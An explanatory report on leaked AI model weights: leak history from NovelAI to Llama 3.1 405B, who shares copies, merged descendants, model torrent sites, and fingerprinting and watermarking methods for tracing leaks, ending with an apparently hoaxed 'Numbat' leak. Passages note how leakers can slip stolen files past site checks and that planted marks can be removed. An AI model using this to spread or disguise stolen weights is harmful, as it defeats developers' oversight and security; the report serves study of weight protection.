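The most serious weakness is the hardware already in use. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Developers of frontier models usually replace a chip within about four years of its release, but the old chips keep working and many go to new owners. Smuggling adds to the supply in the places that controls target. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a middle estimate of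 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Tightening the limits enough to catch small users would also do a lot of damage, because it would block biologists before it stopped fraudsters. Puri compared the four harmful campaigns with ordinary work and found that predicting the structures of 559 proteins, a typical academic job, took more computation than any of the campaigns.

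Whether controls make a difference against a state depends on the size of its operation. If a newer chip does the work of three H100s, the 2,400 chips needed for 10,000 demanding agents equal about 1% of the middle estimate for smuggled hardware. A million such agents would need more than all of the smuggled hardware, and about a third of China's total. A country short of chips can therefore make serious use of stolen weights, but to match a frontier developer it would have to take capacity away from its own companies. China does have a shortage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre in the US. The shortage may not last, since the same page puts growth in the world's capacity for running agents at 4.6 times in a year.

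Controls on chips do nothing to the copies themselves, so someone who can't run the model today can keep it until they can.

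## Who downloads and passes on leaked models

A leaked model stays available only if people keep copies and share them. Several models have leaked since 2022, none of them the strongest of its day, and their histories give some idea of who keeps and shares copies, and why.

### Leaks since 2022

| Model | Date | Size | How the files got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | About 4 GB | Hackers attacked a server |
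| Meta's LLaMA, four versions | March 2023 | About 235 GB | They spread from a release to approved researchers |
| Stability AI's SDXL 0.9 | Mid-2023 | 91.3 GB | They spread from a limited research release |
| Mistral's "Miqu" | January 2024 | About 40 GB | A customer's employee posted them |
| Microsoft's WizardLM 2 | April 2024 | About 280 GB | Microsoft published them, then changed its mind |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 820 GB | A repository was public too early |
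| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 65 GB | A repository was public too early |

Sizes marked "about" are estimated from the number of weights. Miqu's is based on an assumed 4.5 bits per weight, and WizardLM 2's is for the larger of two versions.

Only the NovelAI leak began with a break-in. NovelAI sells AI writing and image tools for $10 to $25 a month. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) recounts that the company launched its image service on 3 October 2022 and that hackers attacked its server three days later. The hackers released the model and its training code, so anyone with a suitable computer could make anime-style pictures for free.

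LLaMA spread from people who had permission to use it. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and let approved researchers download it. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon carried the files and that someone had asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add a torrent link to the official instructions. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, helped distribute the model. Presser, writing as shawwn in *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*, said the files had come straight from Facebook, not from 4chan.

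Miqu also came from someone the developer had trusted. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face and an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released an old Mistral model in quantized form. Although the model was old, it equalled or beat the best model Mistral had published in most of the first tests by hobbyists, and in one test it beat every language model except GPT-4.

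According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 openly, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had little legal ground to object.

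Llama 3.1 405B is the largest model known to have leaked, and the closest to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second of the 67 models Epoch tracked at the time. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives its size as almost 820 GB. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gives 763.84 GB, which is the same amount if the original listing counted in gibibytes. NewBeeNLP thought the owner of a Hugging Face repository had failed to make it private in time. The leak came only about a day before the official release, so people who downloaded it gained very little, but some were evidently willing to download 820 GB to have the model early.

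### How the owners responded

Most of the owners did little to get their models back. According to Analytics India Magazine, Meta took no visible action in the first days after the LLaMA leak, and the torrent stayed up. Later in March 2023, Meta used a copyright notice to remove a download script that Presser had put on GitHub, but this did not affect the torrents. In a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), the two US senators asked Meta for details of any takedown notices and of how it was tracking the model's spread. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would continue its open approach to research. That July, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

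Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove Miqu, and joked that the poster "might consider attribution". Stability AI published version 1.0 of SDXL openly in July 2023. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, had more to lose because it was selling the service that the leak made available for free. In a Hugging Face complaint titled *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, ryuuusyutumodelleaked cites a copyright notice that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022, five weeks after the leak.

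These cases are poor evidence of how well a determined owner could suppress a leaked model. Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI were about to publish the leaked model or a newer version, and Microsoft had already published WizardLM 2. Mistral regarded Miqu as out of date. No large company is known to have put its full legal and financial resources into suppressing a leaked model that earns it billions.

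When a user asked Hugging Face to take Miqu down out of respect for Mistral, people with copies replied in the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*. One promised to upload it again, another said they were already sharing it by torrent, and a third named a different file-sharing network. One reply passed on a comment from a chat group: "report your ethical considerations to my download folder". Such boasts are easy to make, but only a few need to be true for the model to keep circulating.

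No leak of a notable model's weights seems to have become public in 2026, but outsiders did get access to a model that year. In April, Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reported that Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. This was probably the incident with the contractors.

### Merged and further-trained descendants

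Hobbyists who obtain a model's weights often modify them and publish the result under a new name. The modified model keeps most of what the leaked model learned, and it can stay online after the original is gone.

The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a fairly small set of examples. This once produced a complete new set of weights, as large as the old one. A cheaper technique called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each table:

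*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is a table of the model's weights, and *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A LoRA file containing only these thin tables is small enough to email. It is useless without the original model, so each popular one gives people another reason to keep the original.

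After the LLaMA leak, some research groups avoided distributing Meta's weights by publishing only the differences between their own models' weights and Meta's. A user who had LLaMA could add these differences to its weights to get a working copy of the new model. This worked equally well for someone who had downloaded LLaMA from a torrent.

Merging combines two models without any training. The simplest way is to average them:

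*W* = *α* × *W*₁ + (1 − *α*) × *W*₂

Merging works if both models descend from the same ancestor, because their weights are similar enough to mix. Makers of anime image models merged them constantly after the NovelAI leak. If one of the two models came from the leak and *α* is 0.5, half of each weight in the result comes from the leaked model. A second equal merge, with a model that doesn't descend from the leak, reduces that share to a quarter. The share falls more slowly, or not at all, if the other models also descend from the leak. Someone posted the complaint that cites Anlatan's notice on the page of such a merged model, and that model's maker closed the discussion.

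Leaked weights can pass through a long series of developers and hobbyists, as a descendant of Miqu shows. Mistral made Miqu by further training Llama 2, which Meta had published. The leaked files were quantized, which suits people who want to run a model but not those who want to modify it, so somebody converted them back to 16 bits. The conversion could not recover the precision lost in rounding. A hobbyist called wolfram then interleaved layers of the converted model with layers of lzlv, another descendant of Llama 2, and others quantized the result again.

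Hugging Face's *wolfram/miquliz-120b-GGUF* gives the recipe for combining the leaked model Miqu with another model, lzlv. It takes layers 0 to 15 from Miqu, 8 to 23 from lzlv, 17 to 31 from Miqu and so on, until the new model has 137 layers. Of these, 76 come from Miqu, which has 80, so the new model contains nearly all of the leaked one. It has about 120 billion weights. The smallest version stores them at 2.4 bits each and takes up 36 GB, slightly less than Miqu at 4.5 bits.

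The page credits the leaked model and warns that it comes from a "leaked asset" with no licence. Hobbyists had little reason to hide this, because Mistral had not objected. They would have a strong reason to hide their use of a stolen frontier model, and would probably drop the names and credits that make derived models easy to trace.

Size also affects how many modified versions of a leaked model people make. Averaging two models of any size takes little more than disk space and time, but further training requires enough memory to hold the original weights, even with LoRA. For a model with a trillion weights, that would mean renting a server or two, which rules out most of the people who adapted LLaMA and Miqu at home. A leaked frontier model would therefore probably have fewer modified versions, made by people with better equipment.

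### Why people share keys, game code and models

People spread disc keys because they wanted to play or copy films they had paid for, or because they objected to the attempt to suppress a number. In May 2007, after the social news site Digg began deleting posts that contained the AACS key, its users flooded the site with new ones until the company gave up. The number of Google results for the key rose from about 9,000 to nearly 300,000 overnight. Many of the people who posted it probably never decrypted a disc. Reposting took a few seconds and used no disk space, so people could do it purely as a protest.

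Leaked game code attracts fans. In July 2020, about 3 GB of Nintendo's old files, including source code and development tools, appeared on 4chan, and people searched them for characters and levels that the company had cut decades earlier. Modders, who make their own versions of games, also use such code to learn how a game works. Any one game has a limited but lasting audience. Fans still cared about a game from 1996, whereas the page for Miqu's descendant recorded five downloads in a month. That count covers one repository in one format and misses copies that people already had or got elsewhere, but it suggests that demand for a leaked model can nearly vanish while the files remain easy to download.

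A model attracts people because of what it can do, so its audience is more mixed. The first people drawn to LLaMA were hobbyists and researchers. Presser told The Verge that being able to run it on a single AI chip was a "huge leap", because most researchers either had such a chip or knew someone who could lend them one. In a letter written three months after the leak, the senators warned of spam, fraud and malware, but the uses they could name were milder. Somebody had automated profiles and conversations on Tinder, and Stanford University had taken down a chatbot built on LLaMA after it gave wrong answers. Worse uses may have gone undetected, since only three months had passed and criminals do not disclose which model they use.

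The best evidence that many people used a leaked model comes from the NovelAI leak. In October 2022, China had no domestic AI image service, and policy, language and payment barriers made foreign ones hard to use. The leaked model and guides to it then spread quickly on Chinese social media. Zhang and colleagues studied 197,068 orders on a Chinese website where customers commission artists. They compared orders for full-length anime characters, which the model drew well, with orders for wallpaper, which it did not.

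The study's results suggest that the leak cut the average price of character drawings by 47%, more than tripled the number of orders and raised revenue by 76%. The study itself reports a 64% fall in price, 121% more orders and 56% more revenue, but these figures cannot all be right, since the first two would reduce revenue by about 20%. It seems to have read changes in logarithms as percentages. The comparison covers only two kinds of picture, so something else that affected the character market that autumn could explain part of the change. Artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97% of the orders after it. The main users may therefore have been working artists who drew faster with the model's help, although the study did not record who used it.

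Some people want a model that does not refuse requests, and some of them have legitimate reasons. After an attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had defended itself with an open model. According to The Next Web, he said guardrails would have prevented closed models from helping. Security researchers with a similar problem would have a legitimate use for a leaked frontier model, though most of their employers would forbid it.

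Rivals want leaked weights for another purpose, to help train their own models. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, presumably for distillation. A company with the weights could produce the training examples on its own machines. Anthropic would then have no accounts to close, and download counts would not reveal what the company was doing.

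### Free models and the demand for stolen ones

Someone who wants to decrypt a disc has no legal substitute for the key. Someone who wants an AI model has plenty, since Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public ones. A person will normally bother with a leaked model only if:

*V*(leaked) − *V*(free) > *C*

*V* is what each model is worth to that person, and *C* is the added burden of getting and running the leaked model instead of the free one, including disk space, hardware, effort and legal risk. Better free models raise *V*(free), so fewer people want a leaked one.

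People who make sexual deepfakes want exactly what closed models refuse to produce, but they hardly need stolen weights because they can use openly released models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined such material on 4chan, where people also passed around NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu. Two open image models from the Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the synthetic images, and Flux, another open model, accounted for 15.3%. The open video model Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 1.4 million downloads from a single website, Civitai, of versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux adapted to depict particular women. One user may download dozens of files, so this is not a count of users, but free models were plainly meeting a large demand.

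Open general-purpose models are only slightly behind closed ones and are cheap to use. A Hugging Face report from autumn 2026, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, puts the gap at two to five months, though Epoch AI found a longer one on private tests. *Open source* also lists the price of a million output tokens as $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open model, and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Stealing the more expensive model would save a lone user little, because running a trillion-weight model alone on a rented server costs about as much per token as paying for access. A leaked model would appeal more to someone planning to sell access to many users.

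A leaked model tends to draw more interest when it is much better than the free models available. In October 2022, NovelAI's model was unusually good at one popular style of drawing, and the leak reached people in China who had no way to buy the service. Similar barriers exist today, because the leading American developers do not offer their models in every country. Miqu, another leaked model, drew attention when early tests put it near GPT-4 and no free model was as good. Both leaks produced a burst of activity that faded as better models became available.

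When a company withholds a model as too dangerous, it draws attention to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that outsiders had gained access to a model Anthropic described as too dangerous to release, reportedly by guessing its location. They went to this trouble for temporary access. Many more people would probably download the weights if somebody posted a link, some because they wanted a particular dangerous ability and others simply because the company had withheld the model.

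If a leaked frontier model were only months ahead of the free ones, public demand for it would probably be strong for a few weeks and modest afterwards. If it could do something no free model can, demand would last until free models caught up. Free models limit how widely people use a leaked copy more than they limit its survival, since fifty committed holders are enough to preserve it.

Free models also change who wants a leaked one. People who want stories, pictures or help with ordinary code can use a free model, so they have no reason to take a legal risk. That leaves collectors and people who need the leaked model's extra ability, including those who want to break into well-defended systems. Having fewer people in this group makes it easier to contain, but a larger share of them may be dangerous.

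### Torrent sites for models

Until recently, people shared leaked models through Hugging Face, 4chan and general-purpose torrent sites. By late 2026, several torrent sites carried only AI models. They were built for open models, whose files are usually hosted on Hugging Face and can disappear if the uploader deletes them. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*, an anonymous summary, links interest in these sites to fears that the chip company Nvidia might buy Hugging Face and change its rules.

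LibreAGI is a members-only site for sharing AI models, which Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, compared to Noah's ark. Applicants say why they want to join and which models they will share. According to PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), members earn credit for keeping a model available, and they earn more for larger files and longer sharing. A member who shares the only remaining copy, the point at which ordinary torrents tend to fail, earns four times the basic rate. The site counts one copy per person, so nobody can make a rare model look safe by sharing it from three computers.

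If the site closed, another site could rebuild the same swarms from a saved copy of its public catalogue. The catalogue includes the part of each torrent file that identifies the swarm.

So far, members have not had to store much. PyTorchKR counted 33 items on 30 November 2026, totalling about 936 GB, which would fit on $20 worth of disk space. The largest item was 84.5 GB, far smaller than a trillion-weight model even after its weights are rounded. All 30 Hugging Face repositories linked in the catalogue were still online, so members had not yet needed to rescue anything. The public catalogue does not show how many copies of each model exist.

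Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* does publish such counts. The site makes torrents of models on Hugging Face and says that more than 669,000 are eligible. These were the seeders for eight models on its front page:

| Model | Size | Seeders |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 |
| laya | 843 MB | 9 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 6.7 GB | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, rounded | 12 GB | 3 |
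| Ternary-Bonsai-2-27B | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 |
| Xing4.0-29B-A4B | 62 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 |

Three of the four models above 50 GB had a single seeder, which may have been the site's own machine. The page also shows GLM-5.2 with 1,800 seeders, but in what looks like a mock-up of a future feature. Low seeder counts do not prove that few people have these models. The list shows 497,000 downloads for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, apparently on Hugging Face, where it is still free and quick to download. Few people will give up 765 GB of disk space and their upload speed to preserve a file that is in no danger of disappearing. If the original disappeared, some people who had downloaded it might start sharing it.

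Llama Garden has a button for reporting that a torrent has no seeders, which suggests that dead torrents are common. To discourage false reports, it makes the user's computer work on a calculation for about ten seconds before publishing the report. Hugging Bay's *Find And Download Open AI* instead hosts files itself and provides hashes that let users check them.

A leaked closed model would break the rules of the two sites with the clearest conditions. LibreAGI accepts only models that match a public Hugging Face repository and carry one of three permissive licences, and its staff review each upload. Pirate Face lists models under two permissive licences. A leaker can get past either site's checks by putting stolen files on Hugging Face under a false name and licence. LibreAGI's reviewers also make mistakes about licences. PyTorchKR found that the site had listed four quantized models under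 a more permissive licence than the models' own pages gave.

A leaker can use these sites' methods without their consent. Torrent-making programs are free, anyone can copy the credit scheme, and an invitation-only group could run it out of public view. Some hobbyists now have practice in keeping models available, mostly with files of under 100 GB. No one yet knows whether enough of them would keep a terabyte available for years, but people did download the 820 GB Llama model in 2024.

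## Identifying leaked weights and tracing their source

A site that bans leaked models can enforce the ban only if somebody recognises the files. A developer also has to recognise them before it can complain to a host or find out which customer's copy leaked. Lists of known names and hashes miss copies that have been renamed, rounded or trained further, so sites and developers need other ways to recognise a model.

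Developers may want to know three different things about a suspected leak, and each requires different access.

| What the developer wants to know | What it needs | How it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a file is its model or a descendant | The file and the original weights | Compare the weights, or compare what happens inside the two models as they run |
| Whether an online service is running the model | A way to send the service text, and for some methods the probabilities of tokens | Send text to which the model responds in a characteristic way |
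| Which recipient leaked it | The file or the service, and a record of how each recipient's copy differed | Look for a mark that only one copy had |

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues, defines a fingerprint as a property that a model already has and a watermark as a signal that the developer adds on purpose. Other researchers use the words loosely, and many methods published as "fingerprinting" are watermarks by this definition.

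### How keys and source code compare

Anyone can confirm that a decryption key is genuine by trying it on a disc, because a random 128-bit number has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 chance of being the right one.

Whether a leaked key can be traced to its source depends on how the scheme's designers distributed keys. Many players could calculate the AACS key that spread in 2007, so it did not identify any one of them. But AACS also gave players their own device keys. If someone publishes a set of those, the scheme's operators can look up which player or brand of playback software it belongs to.

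AACS also allowed studios to put several versions of short stretches of a film on the same disc, with differences that viewers would not notice. Each player could decrypt only one version of each stretch. With 8 versions at each of 10 points, there are 8^10, or about a billion, combinations. Investigators could then work out from a pirated copy which player had decrypted the film, even if the pirate never published a key.

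Software can match source code by its text. To find edited copies, it splits two sources into overlapping runs of, say, 40 symbols, computes a hash for each run and counts the hashes that appear in both. Even if two programmers had a 50% chance of choosing the same symbol each time, they would write the same 40 in a row only about once in a trillion attempts. A shared run therefore almost always means copying, though both programmers may have copied from the same public library. This matching fails when code is translated into another programming language, so Claw-Code, the Python conversion of Claude Code, probably shares few runs with the original.

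### Comparing the weights

A descendant's weights usually resemble its parent's, because further training moves most of them only slightly. Someone with both files can take the same table from each and calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. The correlation is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Unrelated tables of *n* numbers still correlate slightly by chance, typically by about:

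1 ÷ √*n*

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, so chance correlations between two such tables are around 0.00024. A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to see on a graph, but it is 41 times as large and would almost never occur by chance.

This works only if the tables line up. They may not, because the units inside a neural network have no natural order, and a descendant may have a different number of layers or a different design. Researchers have therefore looked for statistics that stay the same when the numbers are rearranged.

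Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used a very simple one, the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. Each layer of a typical language model has four attention tables, called Q, K, V and O. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of every Q table, from the first layer to the last, and did the same for K, V and O. This gave four curves for each model. They rescaled each curve to remove differences in overall size:

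rescaled value = (*σ* of this layer − average *σ*) ÷ spread of *σ* across layers

If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its curves to the length of the other's. They then calculated the correlation between the matching curves.

The study focused mainly on Pangu Pro MoE, a model that the Chinese company Huawei said it had trained itself. Its curves closely matched those of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's by upcycling, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model.

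The method did well on models whose ancestry is public. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B by further training one of Meta's models, and the two models' curves are almost identical. The curves also stayed close in the documented upcycling of Qwen-1.8B into Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. If the accusation against Huawei is right, the resemblance even persisted through training on as many as 13 trillion tokens, the figure Huawei gave for Pangu.

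But the 0.927 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have 48 layers each, and if layers varied independently, unrelated models with 48 layers would rarely correlate above 0.3. Most pairs did, so models evidently tend to have similar curves whether or not one descends from the other. The 0.927 should therefore be compared with the correlations between other pairs of models, but twelve models make only 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues gave no error rate for their test, so the result is a good reason to investigate Pangu's origins but doesn't establish them on its own.

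Rounding should hardly affect these curves. With 4-bit rounding in blocks of 32, the typical rounding error is about a tenth of the weights' standard deviation and raises that standard deviation by about 0.5%. The increase is similar in every layer, so the rescaling removes most of it. This conclusion comes from a calculation rather than a test, and it may not hold at 2 bits.

An ordinary computer can do the whole comparison because it only has to read the files one table at a time, not run the model.

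### Comparing what happens inside

Investigators can also run both models on the same texts and compare the numbers that come out of a chosen layer. A number from one model means nothing in the other, so they compare relationships between texts instead. For each model, they make a table of how similar every pair of texts looks to it. They then measure how well the two tables agree, often with a score called CKA:

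CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

Here *K* and *L* are the two tables of similarities with their averages removed. The score is 1 if both tables have the same pattern of similarities, regardless of how either model orders its internal units.

According to Liu and colleagues, this approach can still work after the weights have been changed, but it may have trouble distinguishing closely related models of similar design. Any two capable models will treat a recipe as more like a menu than a court ruling, so investigators again need scores from unrelated models as a baseline. They also need the suspect model's weights and enough hardware to run it.

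### Testing an online service

A developer that suspects an online service of running its model can usually only send the service text and read the answers. LLMmap, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues describe, identifies the version of a model from its replies to a few questions, even when the model is part of a larger product. TRAP, another of these methods, searches for an odd string of characters that makes one particular model give an answer chosen in advance, while other models answer differently. The developer can prepare such strings before any leak because it has the weights.

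These tests are less dependable than comparing files because a model's output is partly random and a service may add hidden instructions or filters that change the answers.

A match can also have an explanation other than stolen weights, possibly an innocent one. The service may be buying access from the developer and reselling it, in which case the developer will find the test questions in its own logs. Or the service may be running a model distilled from the developer's, which can behave similarly in some ways without containing any of the developer's weights.

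### Marks planted in the model

With most model watermarks, the developer trains the model to give an unusual reply to a phrase nobody would otherwise type, then sends that phrase to a suspected service and checks for that reply. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) describes a less conspicuous method, in which the model memorises ordinary text and the developer later tests whether a suspect model remembers it.

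The developer first trains the model briefly on 100 secret texts, such as news stories. It also trains a second copy, the reference model, on 1,000 other texts of the same kind. To test a suspect, it takes each secret text and makes several altered versions, replacing 30% of the tokens with similar ones. A model that has memorised a text gives the original a much higher probability than the altered versions. For each text *x*, the developer calculates this difference for the suspect and subtracts the same difference for the reference model:

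*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average log *p*(altered versions of *x*)

score = *d*(suspect) − *d*(reference)

The subtraction corrects for stock phrases that any model gives a high probability. For one LLaMA 2 model that had undergone further training, the test recognised 76 to 79 of the 100 secret texts with the reference model but only 12 to 16 without it.

A text counts as a hit if its score passes a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that at most 5% of similar texts the model had not memorised would pass. An unrelated model should therefore score about 5 hits out of 100 by luck. If the 5% is exact and the texts are independent, the chance of *k* hits is:

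*P*(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from 100. The last column applies this to all of the roughly three million public models on Hugging Face.

| Hits out of 100 | Chance for an unrelated model | False matches among 3 million models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 56% | 1.7 million |
| 10 or more | 2.8% | 85,000 |
| 13 or more | 1 in 680 | 4,400 |
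| 20 or more | 1 in 9.5 million | Probably none |

Thirteen hits would be fairly good evidence against one model the developer already suspected for other reasons, but nearly worthless if the developer had found that model by testing everything on the site.

### How well planted marks survive

Xu and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Before anyone modified them, the marked models scored 97 to 100 hits, which chance could not produce.

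Further training weakened the mark unevenly. In 24 runs with different models, secret texts and training data, the mark produced between 15 and 98 hits, and all but four runs reached the 20 hits needed to rule out a false match across the whole site. An older watermark called HashChain, which uses secret questions and answers, scored zero in all 12 runs. Another watermark, IF, scored from zero to 100% depending on the model.

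Merging did less damage, and EverTracer still worked when Xu and colleagues mixed a marked Mistral model with an unmarked related model so that the marked one made up only a tenth of the mixture. Pruning was more damaging than merging. The marked LLaMA 2 model scored between 13 and 72 hits, depending on how they chose the weights to remove.

Counting hits makes the weaker results look worse than they are, because it ignores how far each text is from the threshold. Xu and colleagues also calculated how often a secret text outscored a text the model had not memorised. Guessing would give 50%. After further training, the figure stayed above 73% even in the runs with fewer than 20 hits, and after pruning it was at least 74%. If they compared 100 texts of each kind, chance would typically move the figure only about 4 points from 50%, so 73% is strong evidence that the model had seen the secret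 texts.

Their main experiments did not include rounding. The mark may well survive at 4 bits, since large models keep most of their capabilities at that level, but this is an untested guess. Liu and colleagues, however, concluded that existing methods often fail after routine changes such as further training and compression.

Marks are harder to protect from someone who tries to remove them than from someone who only adapts the model. MEraser, a separate 2025 study, took several models marked with secret questions and answers and removed the marks with little loss of ability. Xu and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether their own mark would withstand this kind of removal. Finding a mark is still good evidence that a model came from the developer's weights, but a developer should not conclude much from a missing one.

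EverTracer also needs the probabilities that a suspect model gives to the tokens of a text. Some services provide them, but a service hiding its use of leaked weights has good reason to withhold them.

Text watermarks, which some companies add to their models' output, are of little use after a leak. Usually the inference engine adds the watermark by slightly biasing the choice of each token, so a person who runs leaked weights in a different engine gets text without it. But researchers have also trained models to produce such watermarks themselves, and that ability would leak along with the weights.

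### Marks for individual recipients

To find out who leaked a model, a developer must have given each recipient a slightly different copy. One way is to plant a different secret question in each. Another is to change the weights directly. For each recipient, the developer chooses a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, multiplies it by a tiny amount *ε* and adds it to *n* of the weights. When a copy turns up, the developer subtracts the original weights *w* from the leaked ones *w*′ and compares what is left with each recipient's pattern *p*:

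score = Σ *p*ᵢ(*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ) ÷ (*σ*√*n*)

Here *σ* is the typical size of any later changes to the weights, such as rounding errors. Innocent recipients usually score between −2 and 2, while the leaker scores about *ε*√*n* ÷ *σ*. If the developer marks a million weights and the later changes are 100 times as large as the mark, the leaker's score is about 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. With 1,000 recipients, the chance that any innocent one scores above 6 is about one in a million.

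Rounding does not erase a mark of this kind, even one far smaller than the rounding step. In the earlier 4-bit example, the step was 0.171 and the typical rounding error would be about 0.05, so the mark would be a hundredth of that, or 0.0005. Nearly all the weights round to the same value with or without the mark, but about 3 in 1,000 round to the next level up or down. Over a million weights, that is enough to reveal the pattern. This calculation assumes that later changes to the weights are unrelated to the pattern, which would not be true if somebody were trying to remove it.

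Miqu is the only leaked language model whose developer said it carried a watermark. Mistral's Arthur Mensch blamed a customer's employee for the leak and called the copy "quantised (and watermarked)", VentureBeat reported. He did not say that the watermark had led Mistral to the employee, and nobody is publicly known to have been identified through it. Mistral may have learned the source from the customer or the employee. Mensch also didn't say whether each customer's copy had its own watermark. If they all had the same one, it would have shown only that the model was Mistral's.

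Users had already guessed, without a watermark, that Miqu came from Mistral. Its Hugging Face page listed the same prompt format that Mistral's models use, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, publicly wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized".

### Numbat

It can also be unclear whether a supposed leak is real. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user called burner22 offered 772 files totalling 7.72 TB around 1 November 2026, described as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model. If genuine, it would have been by far the most serious leak of weights yet. Sceptics suspected that the files contained random numbers.

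The evidence burner22 offered was poor. The name "numbat" came from a comment in the Claude Code source that leaked in March, "Remove this section when we launch numbat", which anyone could have read by then. Fortune had also published another codename, Capybara, from a leaked draft blog post. burner22 also pointed out that the file sizes and labels were consistent and that every block of 4-bit numbers decoded correctly. Random data would also decode correctly, because every combination of 4 bits is a valid number in this format.

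Hugging Face displayed 6.8 trillion weights, about half the 14 trillion that burner22 claimed. The site probably counted each byte as one weight, but the format, NVFP4, packs two weights into each byte. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight including the scales, so 7.72 TB would hold about 13.7 trillion weights, close to burner22's figure. burner22 also said Anthropic had used this format to run tests on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips, so it would be an odd choice, though not an impossible one.

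The displayed size also doesn't show that a model exists. Hugging Face adds up the sizes declared at the start of each file and never reads the weights, according to the page for *leviathan-19t*, a deliberately empty 19-trillion-weight model. Another user created *vacuum-16t*, an empty 8.25 TB model, by sending less than a megabyte, because users only have to upload repeated data once. Random numbers don't repeat, so a hoaxer who wanted 7.72 TB of them would have had to upload all of it, which takes 17 hours at 1 Gbit/s. Repeating a smaller block would have been much quicker.

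Somebody with a single file of about 10 GB could have checked whether it held only random numbers. An *n* × *n* matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation *σ* stretches any input by a factor of at most about 2*σ*√*n*. A trained matrix usually stretches inputs much more than that in a few directions. Running the model on ordinary text is a more decisive check, because a working model's loss would fall far below 11.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among Numbat's 131,072 tokens. The weights would fit on four servers with eight B300 chips each, which would cost roughly $350 an hour in all.

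No known public test of this kind has shown that Numbat works, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed that the files are its own. A hoax is much more likely than a real leak, since burner22 could have posted a sample of the model's output but offered only facts about the files. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month, but Hugging Face counts requests for small files such as the settings, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people downloaded the full 7.72 TB.

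Even a low loss would show only that Numbat was a working model. Proving that it was Anthropic's would require comparing it with the original weights, which only Anthropic has. A company in that position may prefer to say nothing, because by confirming a leak it would let everyone know that the files are worth keeping.

### Whom tracing can reach

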